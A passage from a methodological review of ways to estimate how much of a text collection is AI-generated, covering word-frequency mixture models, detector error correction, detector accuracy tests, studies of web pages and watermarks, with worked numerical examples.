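Two further tests show that the estimate responds much more to reviews a model has expanded from an outline than to reviews it has only proofread. In the first, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct the typos and grammar in every review in a human-written set. The estimate for ICLR rose only from 1.5% to 2.2%, and it changed about as little for the other two conferences. In the second, they reduced human reviews to outlines of incomplete sentences, had a model expand these into full reviews, and mixed the results with human reviews. When the expanded reviews made up 25% of the mixture, the estimates were 22.7% for ICLR and about 20.5% for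 the other two conferences.

The difference arises because the machine set consists of reviews that GPT-4 wrote in full. An expanded outline has nearly the same vocabulary as those reviews, while a proofread review keeps almost all of the reviewer's own vocabulary. Intermediate editing is partly counted. If a model edited every sentence in a collection and this moved the word rates a third of the way from the human to the machine level, the estimate would be about 33%.

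The estimate also depends on which model wrote the machine set. When Liang and colleagues generated it with GPT-3.5, an older model, and tested the method on reviews by GPT-4, a true share of 10% was estimated at 14.7% for ICLR and 15.3% for NeurIPS. An error of about 5 points is large when the true share is 10%, though they describe the method as able to generalise from one model to the other. GPT-3.5 probably uses the telltale adjectives less often than GPT-4 does. Its machine rates would then be too low for the test reviews, and the estimate would be too high because it divides by the gap between the human and machine rates. Changing only the wording of the prompt caused smaller errors, of up to 2.8 points for ICLR and 3.9 for CoRL.

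The estimate also depends on which kind of word is used. For reviews from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing, the estimated AI-generated share was 11.7% using adverbs, 16.9% using adjectives and 25.5% using nouns, each with an interval of about half a percentage point either way. The published intervals do not account for any of this variation.

### Why two studies found 35% and 18%

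In April 2024, two groups published results for computer-science abstracts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. One group estimated about 35% and the other about 18%.

Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, studied one million papers. They gave GPT-3.5 abstracts from before ChatGPT with the prompt "revise the following sentences" and measured how the frequency of each word changed. In computer science, "significant" became twice as frequent, while "is" fell by 14% and "are" by 17%. In real abstracts, the frequency of both verbs had been steady for years but also fell in 2023, by more than 10%.

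Their estimate comes from a simpler equation than the likelihood. For each word,

observed frequency − baseline = β × baseline × rate of change under revision

With hundreds of words, no single β satisfies every equation, so Geng and Trotta chose the value with the smallest sum of squared errors. They used known mixtures to decide which words to include. For the period from October 2023 to early January 2024, their estimate of β was about 35% in computer science and between 10% and 20% in astrophysics and condensed-matter physics. The rise in mathematics was much smaller.

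In *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the likelihood method to the same archive and estimated that a model had substantially modified 17.5% of the sentences in computer-science abstracts in February 2024. To produce the machine reference text, they had a model condense each human paragraph into an outline and then write a new paragraph from the outline alone, because a model given only a title would have invented results.

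A model that revises sentences keeps many of the author's words, while one that expands an outline supplies nearly all of them. The machine rates of marker words should therefore be higher in the expanded outlines, so the same abstracts can give different estimates of the AI share depending on which machine texts are used as the reference. Suppose a word has a human baseline of 10% and an observed rate of 13.5%. If revision raises its rate to 20%, the estimated share is 3.5/10, or 35%. If expansion from an outline raises it to 30%, the estimated share is 3.5/20, or 17.5%.

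These rates are invented. The studies also differ in their words, baselines and fitting methods, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Growth in use can't explain the gap, because the lower figure is for the later date. Geng and Trotta's test supports the explanation based on prompts. When they calibrated on their usual prompt but made the test abstracts with a slightly more specific one, most estimates were too high. They therefore call their result "LLM impact" rather than a proportion, and note that it could exceed 1 if authors use prompts that change the text more than theirs did.

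Geng and Trotta's 35% is the amount of revision with one particular prompt that would produce the observed change in vocabulary, and the 17.5% is the corresponding amount of writing from outlines. Neither figure is the share of authors who used ChatGPT. Authors presumably used it for both tasks, as well as for translation and proofreading, in proportions that neither study measured. Papers that disclose using a model could in principle supply more realistic machine rates, but they are rare. Liang's group found two in a random sample of 200 computer-science papers from February 2024.

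That count comes from *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), which extended the analysis to 1.12 million papers and to September 2024. The trend in the estimates is easier to trust than their level because the reference texts and the procedure stayed much the same.

| Abstracts | November 2022 | September 2024 |
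|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 18.0% |
| Nature journals | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% |

The estimates for November 2022 again show the false prevalence of 2% to 3%, since ChatGPT was released only on the last day of that month. The estimates began to rise about five months after the release. Within computer-science papers, they were higher for abstracts, introductions and conclusions than for methods and experiments. Holzwarth and colleagues used excess words to find a similar pattern in biomedicine.

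In this study Liang and colleagues used the full vocabulary rather than adjectives alone, and recovered known AI shares of up to 25% with errors below 3.5 percentage points. They report that the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones, and that subtracting the false prevalence still leaves about 19% for computer science. But given the bias they report, an estimate as high as 22.5% is more likely to need raising than lowering, at least if authors used models in the way the outlines simulate.

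### Mixtures of several models

By 2026 authors could choose among many models with different habits, so a machine set from a single one no longer represented what they used. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic rewrite 2,000 abstracts from 2022. Each model worked once from a short request to revise and once from a long prompt that cast it as a professional editor. Every combination of model and prompt then has its own share in the mixture. For each word w,

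observed frequency / predicted frequency ≈ β₀ + Σ βₘₚ × (frequency of w under model m and prompt p / human frequency of w)

where β₀ is the human share and all the shares add up to 1. The predicted frequency comes from a straight line through the years up to 2021. A computer searches for the set of shares that fits 2,741 common words with the smallest squared error.

Geng and colleagues found almost no machine text before October 2022. After that, the share resembling GPT-3.5 rose and then fell, as expected if authors moved on to newer models. Some words show the same turnover. "Together" became rarer in abstracts and then much more common, which fits older models underusing the word and newer ones overusing it. These newer models have also dropped "delve" and "intricate", so a machine reference set from 2023 would miss much of the text that authors write with newer models.

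The shares of particular models are less certain than this general pattern. If two models use the listed words at nearly the same rates, moving 10 percentage points of share from one to the other hardly changes the fit, so we can't tell from the data which division is right. Geng and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained classifiers to identify which model had written an abstract. Accuracy was about 80% to 90% with two candidate models but only about 60% with four. When they estimated the shares from 126 very common words such as "the" and "of", the estimates varied more from month to month, probably because models use these words at similar rates.

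The same difficulty can affect the total. A model that edits lightly changes little of the human original, so its word rates stay close to the human baseline. A small error in the baseline can then cause the fit to assign a large share to light editing. Adding gentler prompts makes the mixture more realistic, but it also makes human and machine text harder to separate. In the experiment, the newer models' revisions kept more of the original wording than the older models' did, which suggests that this problem will grow.

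### Why the method fails on single texts

The likelihood formula works for a collection of any size, so one can apply it to each text separately and average the results. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026) test this approach in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*. KAKENHI is a Japanese research grant programme, and the category they studied funds about 12,000 projects a year, nearly all with a short abstract in Japanese. They had one model turn abstracts from 2018 to 2021 into outlines and two other models write new abstracts from the outlines. Then they fitted a separate machine share to each abstract.

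The mean estimated AI share was 0.149 for human abstracts, where it should have been 0, and 0.888 for machine abstracts, where it should have been 1. Among abstracts for fiscal year 2022 projects, which researchers wrote before ChatGPT existed, 13.7% had an estimated share of at least one half.

The two-adjective example shows how such an error arises. For a single sentence, the likelihood is a straight line in β, so the estimate is 1 if a model is more likely than a person to write the sentence, and 0 otherwise. People write a sentence with only "intricate" 7% of the time and one with both adjectives 3% of the time, and both kinds get an estimate of 1. The estimated share for human sentences therefore averages 10%, however many sentences there are, because no estimate can fall below zero to offset the high ones. Fitting one share to all the sentences avoids this, because the many sentences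 with "clear" lower the estimate.

Longer texts should be less affected, because each contains more evidence. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* assigns a comparable AI-writing fraction to each full biomedical paper, and papers from 2021 and 2022 average about 0.05. To allow for this, the study classes scientists as low users of models if their later papers average below 0.05, and as high users only if they average above 0.15.

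For the Japanese abstracts, Koshiba and Ida-Kimura relied mainly on a BERT classifier. It classified 99.7% of single abstracts correctly in tests, compared with 93.2% for the word-based method, although the machine abstracts in these tests came from the same two models as those in its training data. The classifier flagged 0.7% of abstracts in 2022 and 19.2% in 2026, while the average share from the word-based method rose from 0.183 to 0.390. Both measures changed little until 2024, rose in 2025 and rose sharply in 2026. They agree less well on the level. If human abstracts average 0.183 and machine ones 0.888, the word-based results imply a machine share of about 29% in 2026, compared with the 19.2% that the classifier flagged.

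### Assumptions compared with excess-word counting

Both approaches depend on the human baseline. For papers, Liang's group took its baseline from 2020 texts without projecting a trend, so any later change in human vocabulary can enter the estimate as machine text. Mixture models don't require a fixed baseline, since *Beyond Via* fits one to a projected trend.

Unlike an excess count, a mixture model needs machine reference texts that resemble what authors actually got from their models, and the likelihood version also assumes that words occur independently. But a mixture model uses evidence that an excess count ignores, such as words that models avoid and the combination of words within a sentence, and it estimates the AI-generated share instead of giving only a lower bound.

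That estimate is too low if authors' models changed the text less than the reference prompt did, as in the proofreading test, and too high if they changed it more. By contrast, a lower bound based on excess words holds for any model and prompt, as long as the baseline is right.

Authors also edit model output. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native and non-native English speakers may use models equally often, but that native speakers are better at noticing and removing unnatural style words. The excess-word estimate would then be lower for native speakers but still a valid lower bound. A mixture estimate would also fall, and a reader who took it at face value would wrongly conclude that native speakers use models less.

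## Counting a detector's flags and correcting for its errors

Many recent estimates start from a ready-made detector instead of word rates. The analyst runs it on every text and counts the flags. The detector flags some human texts, which raises the count, and misses some AI texts, which lowers it. Unless these errors happen to be equal in number, the share of flagged texts differs from the prevalence of AI text.

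### From flags to prevalence

The one-word formula corrects for both errors if a flag takes the place of the word. The false-positive rate then acts as the human baseline and the sensitivity as the machine rate, so the machine share is

β = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In medicine this correction is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening, where a test also misses some people who have the disease and flags some who don't.

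Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 100 of 1,000 texts. The corrected estimate of the AI-generated share is (10 − 1) / (85 − 1), or 10.7%. That means about 107 AI texts, of which the detector caught 91 and missed 16, and 893 human texts, of which it wrongly flagged 9. The two kinds of error partly offset each other, so the uncorrected figure of 10% was nearly right.

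Now suppose the detector flags only 1.5% of the texts. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the estimate is 0.5/84, or 0.6%. If the false-positive rate is half a percentage point higher, at 1.5%, the estimate falls to zero. At 2%, the estimate would be negative, and most analysts would report zero. Anyone who averages the estimates for many small groups should keep the negative values, since rounding them up to zero raises the average.

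Sensitivity matters more when AI text is common. If sensitivity were 50% instead of 85%, the first estimate would rise from 10.7% to 18.4%, but the second only from 0.6% to 1.0%.

Measuring the false-positive rate therefore takes a large test when AI text is rare. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and its rival GPTZero on 200 human texts, and neither made an error. But a detector with a false-positive rate of 1.5% would pass that test about one time in twenty, so this test can't settle the case above. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran a much larger test in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, which puts its false-positive rate on such abstracts below about 0.11%.

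An analyst who controls the threshold can instead choose the false-positive rate. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) ran an open detector called MELD on philosophy papers and preprints. For each source, Noichl set the threshold to flag 1% of the material from 2021 and 2022. About 12% of the published text from 2026 scored above that threshold. MELD's developers report a sensitivity of 99.7% at this setting on their own data, which would make the corrected share 11.1%. But Noichl suspects that MELD is less sensitive to text from the newest models, and with a sensitivity of 70% the share would be 15.9%.

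The false-positive rate can also differ between groups within a collection. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, citing the amount of AI text in them. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, checked that claim with Liang's likelihood method and with Pangram. On papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true share of AI text was close to zero, the likelihood method estimated 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers. Reviews evidently resembled machine text even before ChatGPT. If the same false-positive rate had been subtracted from both groups, most of that 11-point gap would have remained and been mistaken for a difference in AI use.

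Elazar and Antoniak put each group's own rate into the Rogan-Gladen formula and estimated 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers in 2025. Pangram, which had no false positives on the earlier papers, gave 43.3% and 23.3%. Both methods give higher estimates for reviews than for other papers, but the size of the difference varies.

### How well detectors classify single texts

The correction needs the detector's error rates, which several tests since 2025 have measured. The same tests show to what extent single items still cannot be classified.

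Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and consumer reviews, and had four models write matching ones. The commercial detector Pangram, with its threshold at the middle of its scale, flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1% and 3% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero, also commercial, flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed at most 3% of the AI ones. A third commercial detector, Originality.ai, flagged 0.1% of the human passages, but it missed 3% of the text from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37% of the text from Claude Opus 4. An older open detector flagged 95% of the human passages, so counting its flags would be useless.

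These are strong results for Pangram and GPTZero, but only Pangram stayed fairly accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words. GPTZero missed substantially more of the AI text at that length, and Originality.ai did not score some of the passages. Pangram's false-positive rate on these short passages was zero for news and blogs, 1.9% for product reviews and 2.5% for restaurant reviews. Those rates come from small samples, but even a 2% rate would matter in a labelling pool where few answers are machine-written.

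Epoch AI, a research institute, ran a harder test of the detector versions available in June 2026. It used 495 passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, by 99 established writers. Three recent models wrote passages for comparison, some from a short plain prompt and others from a prompt that included five passages by one of the writers to imitate.

| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
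|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI from a plain prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI imitating a scientific author, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Pangram missed 48% of the scientific imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, though that figure is based on 33 passages. Originality.ai's false positives were mostly in fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human-written passages.

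Edited text is harder still. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 642 published abstracts from four fields, about half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash either refined each abstract or wrote a new one from the article. The refining prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose, so it allowed more than grammar correction. The table gives the share of abstracts that each detector flagged.

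| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts, refined by a model | 64% | 38% |
| New abstracts written by a model from the 2013–15 articles | 97% | 84% |
| Originals, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |

Karr and colleagues then passed the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" (software that rewrites text to evade detectors). Both detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the results. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely robust to a different humanizer, StealthGPT, which caused GPTZero to miss about half or more of the AI text in most genres. A detector that is robust to one humanizer is evidently not always robust to another.

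Patrick Traynor of the University of Florida and his co-authors argue that current detectors are neither effective nor robust, according to the university (2026). Their criticism fits humanized text, but the best commercial detectors now classify ordinary chatbot output of a few hundred words almost without error if it comes from models they cover. The premise that single items can't be classified is therefore out of date for such output, though it still holds for many edited drafts, for disguised text, and for some output from new models.

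### When the error rates do not carry over

The correction assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rates in the new collection as in the test. Sensitivity is the more likely of the two rates to change, because it depends on which models people used and what they asked for.

Nakajima and Mizuno measured how well detectors catch text from new models. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite abstracts from a scientific journal, and trained detectors on the results. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the same model they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models tested this way, but 26.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

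These two models also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. Across all pairs of models, a detector trained on one model did worse on the other the more their word frequencies differed. Pangram had the same weakness, missing most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites while flagging almost no human abstracts.

A drop of this kind can make an estimate miss nearly all the AI text in a collection. Suppose that 30% of a set of abstracts are Muse-Glimmer rewrites and the detector catches 3.8% of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 1.8% of the collection. An analyst who still assumes a sensitivity of 99% will estimate an AI share of 0.9%. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught even fewer rewrites, at most 0.6% of those by GPT-5 and later OpenAI models. This is below its false-positive rate, so its flags give almost no information about how much text came from those models.

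Nakajima and Mizuno also compared two ways of covering all 23 models. A single detector trained on a mixture of the rewrites flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Running 23 separate detectors and flagging an abstract if any of them flagged it caught at least 98.6% of the rewrites from every model, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. The single detector is better for screening manuscripts, because no journal could falsely accuse about one in eight honest authors.

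The 23 detectors can be the better choice for estimating prevalence, because an analyst can subtract a high false-positive rate but can't correct for a sensitivity that depends on an unknown mix of models. If 20% of a collection came from Muse-Glimmer, the single detector would flag 13.9% of it, and an analyst who assumed its median sensitivity of 97% would estimate 13.6%. The 23 detectors would give about 20% whichever of the models had written the AI text. Their disadvantage is that an error of one point in their false-positive rate of 11.9% moves the estimate by almost a point. When AI text is rare, that error could be larger than the one caused by the single detector's uncertain sensitivity.

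Editing also changes a detector's sensitivity. In the results of Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 15% of the recent original abstracts and GPTZero flagged 9%. If a model had written every AI-assisted abstract from the article's text, the corrected shares would be 15% for Pangram and 11% for GPTZero. If authors had only used a model to refine their abstracts, the shares would be 23% and 24%. The detectors agree much more closely under the second assumption, as expected if most authors used a model for revision. With only 336 recent abstracts, the agreement could be partly chance, but comparing detectors with different sensitivities is an easy way to check assumptions about how authors used AI, which analysts usually leave untested.

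The false-positive rate can depend on who wrote the text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), a review of the field, cites a 2023 study in which a detector flagged up to 8% of genuine abstracts. It also cites a 2024 article reporting that false positives fall disproportionately on non-native English speakers. Both predate the current versions of the commercial detectors, so the size of the problem today is uncertain. Even a modest difference in the rate would distort an estimate. Suppose a detector with 85% sensitivity flags 5% of the answers from a pool of raters. Assuming a false-positive rate of 1%, the estimated share of AI-generated answers is 4.8%. If most of the raters write English as a second language and their false-positive rate is actually 4%, the correct estimate is 1.2%.

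Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long and academic words, so theologians could be at greater risk of false accusations. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which makes a false-positive rate above about 4% unlikely. Unless the style of human theologians has changed a great deal since then, most of the 27% is probably AI use.

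Both error rates also depend on which verdicts count as a flag. GPTZero labels an essay "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives a confidence level. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), its false-positive rate per essay was very low for the "AI" label but about ten times as high when "Mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted as flags.

The unit matters in the same way, because a longer document gives a detector more chances to make an error. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier that wrongly flagged 6.2% of human paragraphs from the UK parliament. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one paragraph in nearly half of all ten-paragraph human statements. They decided to ignore paragraphs about which the classifier was unsure. It then flagged at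 least one paragraph in 2.4% of the statements from 2021 and 15.5% of those from 2026. When applied to whole statements, it flagged 0.1% in 2021 and 2.1% in 2026. Subtracting the 2021 rates leaves about 13 percentage points for paragraphs and 2 for whole statements, so false positives explain little of the gap between the two units. Many of the statements probably contain only a few machine-written paragraphs.

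### Quantification and verified samples

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem quantification: estimating how common a class is without needing to classify each item correctly. George Forman, whose papers from 2005 to 2008 gave the field much of its vocabulary, called counting flags without correction "classify and count". His "adjusted count" is the Rogan-Gladen formula.

Counting flags throws away information, since a text that barely passes the threshold counts as much as one that scores far above it. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described a method that instead uses the classifier's estimate of the probability that each text is AI-generated. That probability depends on the share of AI text in the training data. Suppose half the training texts were AI-generated and the classifier gives a new text a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. In a collection where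 only 10% of texts are AI-generated, the prior odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this text fall to 4 to 9 and the probability to 31%.

The analyst doesn't know the 10% in advance, so the method starts with a guess at the share. It adjusts every text's probability to that guess, takes the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next guess, and repeats both steps until the share stops changing. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the result is the share with the highest likelihood, as in the mixture model for adjectives.

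Both methods assume that human and AI texts each look the same in the collection as in the training data, and that only their proportions differ. Muse-Glimmer would make the second method fail for the same reason as the first. Checking a random sample from the collection itself avoids the assumption.

Suppose a detector flags 10% of 100,000 texts. An investigator establishes the true origin of 200 random flagged texts and finds that a model wrote 180, or 90%. Among 400 random unflagged texts, a model wrote 8, or 2%. The estimated share is

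0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%

with a 95% interval from about 9.5% to 12.1%. This calculation uses no false-positive rate or sensitivity from elsewhere. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged texts, because there are so many of them, so the larger sample should go there.

It is hard to establish which texts are actually AI-generated. A doctor can confirm a screening result with a better test, but there is usually no better test for a finished text, and a second detector may share the errors of the first. In the study of admissions essays, the false-positive rate could be estimated from old essays, but the miss rate could not, because it was not known which recent applicants had used AI. A verified sample is realistic only where someone has records of how people wrote, or can have a random subset of the work done under observation.

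### Two studies of the web

The best-known figures for the web come from detector counts. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* covers 490,000 English-language pages, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives public web pages. Pew ran the pages through an open detector made by the company behind Pangram and counted every page that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This count includes pages that a model had only edited.

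In July 2026 the detector flagged 10% of all pages and 35% of those with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT. The second figure comes closer to describing new writing, but it is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew Research Center notes that these pages are not a random subset.

If the detector flags 35% of newer pages, including those without dates, and 1% of older pages, then newer pages must make up about 26% of the snapshot to give the overall rate of 10%. If they make up half of it, the detector must flag about 19% of them. Because some pages are undated, we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

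Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.61. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When both detectors call nearly every page human, they will agree on most pages even if their flags are unrelated. If they flagged equal numbers of pages, the 96% agreement and 0.61 kappa imply roughly the following for every 1,000 pages.

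| | Commercial detector flags | Commercial detector does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Open detector flags** | 34 | 20 |
| **Open detector does not flag** | 20 | 926 |

Of the pages that either detector flags, the other classifies more than a third as human. The totals still match because the disagreements cancel out. A count can therefore be steadier than the classifications behind it, but the match isn't strong evidence that the total is right, because Pew chose the threshold of 0.2 to bring the open detector's results close to those of the commercial one, and both detectors come from the same company.

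Pew published uncorrected shares, but its figures for 2021 and 2022 give a false-positive rate for each type of web address. The last column below shows the corrected shares, assuming a sensitivity of 85%.

| Address | Flagged, 2021–22 | Flagged, 2026 | Corrected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| .edu | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| .gov | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

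The correction barely changes the figure for .com pages but lowers the .edu figure by about 40%. AI text looks nine times as common on .com pages as on .edu pages before the correction, and about sixteen times as common after it. The .gov figure is based on five flagged pages out of 669, and false positives alone would have produced about two.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at 35%, but for websites that were new in the first half of 2025. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive and took the longest paragraph on each page, discarding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. Pangram then classified the paragraphs as AI-generated, AI-assisted or human. Their comparison of four detectors used only 20 human and 20 AI texts for each range of lengths, too few to measure a small error rate. The estimated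 share was about zero in the months before ChatGPT, which is better evidence against false positives. They disclose that Pangram gave them a research grant for using its detector, and that they applied for the grant after choosing the detector.

Pew describes the two findings of 35% as broadly in line. However, Pew's figure covers pages dated from late 2022 to July 2026, including the early months when AI text was rare, so the share among its newest pages must be above 35%. The match is also weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent methods, because any error common to Pangram's detectors would affect both studies. Pew's 10% for all pages is less than half the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for crawlable pages a month later. That gap is too large to be sampling error, so it must come from differences in the pages, the detectors or the definition of AI text.

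### Watermarks

All the methods so far need an estimate of what human text is like. A watermark makes this unnecessary. It is a hidden statistical signal that a company adds to its model's output by changing how the model picks words. Because the company designs the signal, it can calculate exactly how often the signal will appear by chance in human text.

*Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the share of watermarked words in a text. The same calculation applies to words pooled from a whole collection. One of the paper's examples is the Gumbel-max watermark, which OpenAI has implemented internally. A secret key and the preceding words determine a number U between 0 and 1 for every possible next word. The watermark picks the word with the largest log(U)/P, where P is the probability the model gives that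 word. Over many keys, each word still comes up with probability P, so readers don't notice the watermark.

Someone with the key can recompute U for every word in a text. A person writes without knowing these numbers, so in human text they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the topic, the decade or the writer's first language. In watermarked text they tend to be high. If the model always had two equally likely words to choose from, it would pick the one with the larger U. The chosen word's U would then be below 0.1 only when both numbers were, which would happen 1% of the time.

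Suppose that 6.4% of the words in a collection have a U below 0.1. Human text would give exactly 10% and watermarked text 1%, so the watermarked share is

(10 − 6.4) / (10 − 1) = 40%

An analyst can get the first number in the denominator without old texts or a projected trend, but still has to estimate the second, because it depends on how many plausible words the model had at each step. Li and colleagues suggest measuring it on watermarked text from a comparable open model. Setting it to zero gives 3.6/10, or 36%, which is a lower bound like the one from excess words.

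Lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 brings this floor much closer to the true share, since watermarked text almost never has values of U that low. But then only about 60 words in 10,000 fall below the cutoff, so the standard error rises from about 2.4 to 7.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues derive an estimator that uses every word and gives the most weight to the values of U that best separate the two sources. They prove that no other estimator based on these values has a smaller average error, up to a constant factor and the error in the reference rate from the open model.

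A more widely used watermark doesn't let an analyst determine the watermarked share from the text alone. It randomly divides the vocabulary into a green and a red list at each step and makes green words more likely. If half the vocabulary is green, human text will contain 50% green words. Suppose a collection contains 60%. Perhaps 20% of the words are watermarked and all of those are green, or 50% are watermarked and 70% of those are green. Li and colleagues prove that no amount of text can distinguish between such possibilities, because each word is only counted as green or not green. The analyst can still say that the share is at least 20%, or measure the model's green rate separately to calculate the share.

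Editing removes part of the signal from either kind. Since U depends on the preceding words, replacing one word also changes the numbers for the next few. If each number depends on the four preceding words, one replacement can erase the watermark from five words. The estimate is therefore the share of words whose watermark has survived, which can be well below the share the model wrote.

The larger limitation is that a watermark identifies text only from models that use it. Text from any other model has the same even spread of numbers as human text, so the estimate counts it as human. If models wrote 40% of a collection and half of that came from a model without a watermark, the estimate would be 20% even if it measured the watermarked share perfectly. A writer can also deliberately get watermarked text counted as human by having a model without a watermark rephrase it.

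## Setting the human and machine reference rates as both change

Every method described so far, apart from watermarks, needs a human baseline, which nobody has been able to observe in published text since November 2022. Most also need a machine rate, which changes as companies release new models and authors learn to use them differently.

The machine share itself determines which of the two rates matters more. In the formula for one marker word, with human baseline p, machine rate m and machine share β, a small error in either rate changes the estimate by about

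error in p × −(1 − β) / (m − p)

error in m × −β / (m − p)

In the earlier example, with human and machine rates of 5% and 10% and a true share of 20%, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the baseline moved the estimate by 1.6 points. The same error in the machine rate moves it by only 0.4 points. At a true share of 80%, the two figures swap. The main concern therefore shifts from the baseline to the machine rate once most people use models.

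### How far a wrong baseline moves the estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues need only the baseline p and the observed share q of papers containing a marker. Their estimate is

β = (q − p) / (1 − p)

Differentiating with respect to p, while holding q fixed, gives the effect of a small error in the baseline:

dβ/dp = −(1 − q) / (1 − p)²

The minus sign means that a baseline set too low makes the estimate too high. The size of the effect depends heavily on 1 − p, the share of papers that would contain no marker if nobody had used a model.

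Their results by country show how much this varies. They publish q and the estimate for each country, which together determine the baseline.

| Full papers | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a marker in 2022 | 91% | 75% |
| Contained a marker in 2025 (q) | 95% | 97% |
| Estimated share with AI help, 2025 | 28% | 82% |
| Implied human baseline, 2025 (p) | 93% | 83% |
| Change in the estimate per point of baseline error | about 10 points | about 1 point |
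| Estimate if the baseline had stayed at its 2022 level | 44% | 88% |

The inputs are rounded to whole percentages, so the true sensitivity could be about 9 to 12 points for the United Kingdom and about 0.9 to 1.4 points for China. The difference between the countries is much larger than the uncertainty from rounding.

Without AI, about 7% of papers from the United Kingdom would have lacked a marker, and 5% actually lack one. The estimate depends on this two-point difference, which a one-point error in the baseline would halve or increase by half. In China, the share of papers without a marker fell from an expected 17% to 3%, so the same error would have little effect.

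The baseline alone can't explain the gap between the two countries. For the British estimate to reach 82%, the baseline would have to be 72%, yet 91% of British papers already contained a marker in 2022. But the estimates for the United Kingdom (28%), Australia (31%) and France (33%) are too close together, and too sensitive to the baseline, to rank those countries.

The published standard errors are 7 points for the United Kingdom and 2 for China, so they reflect some of this difference. They allow for the scatter of the yearly figures around a straight line from 2018 to 2022, but they assume that the line continues. (The variance formula in the paper also omits the squares on the two derivatives, so anyone who reuses it should put them back.)

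A straight-line projection can be wrong even when AI has had no influence. Cokyasar fitted the trend in engineering abstracts up to a false ChatGPT release date in 2018, 2019 or 2020, then compared the projection with later years that still preceded the real release. The marker words appeared 4% to 7% more often than projected because their earlier rise was slightly curved. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined all 14,262 papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction and found that the shift towards longer words and harder prose began before authors could have used a language model. Anyone who fitted a line to the earlier, slower trend would attribute part of that shift to AI.

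Control words don't solve the problem, because their use can change for reasons that are just as hard to identify. Almost all of the shortfall in Cokyasar's four control words came from "moreover", which appeared 500 times per million words instead of the 621 implied by the trend. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, also found that the trend for "moreover" turned downward after 2022 in all four collections of preprint abstracts they studied. Models may avoid the word, or its long rise among human authors may have ended, but we can't determine which from word counts alone.

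### Calibrating on papers that disclose AI use

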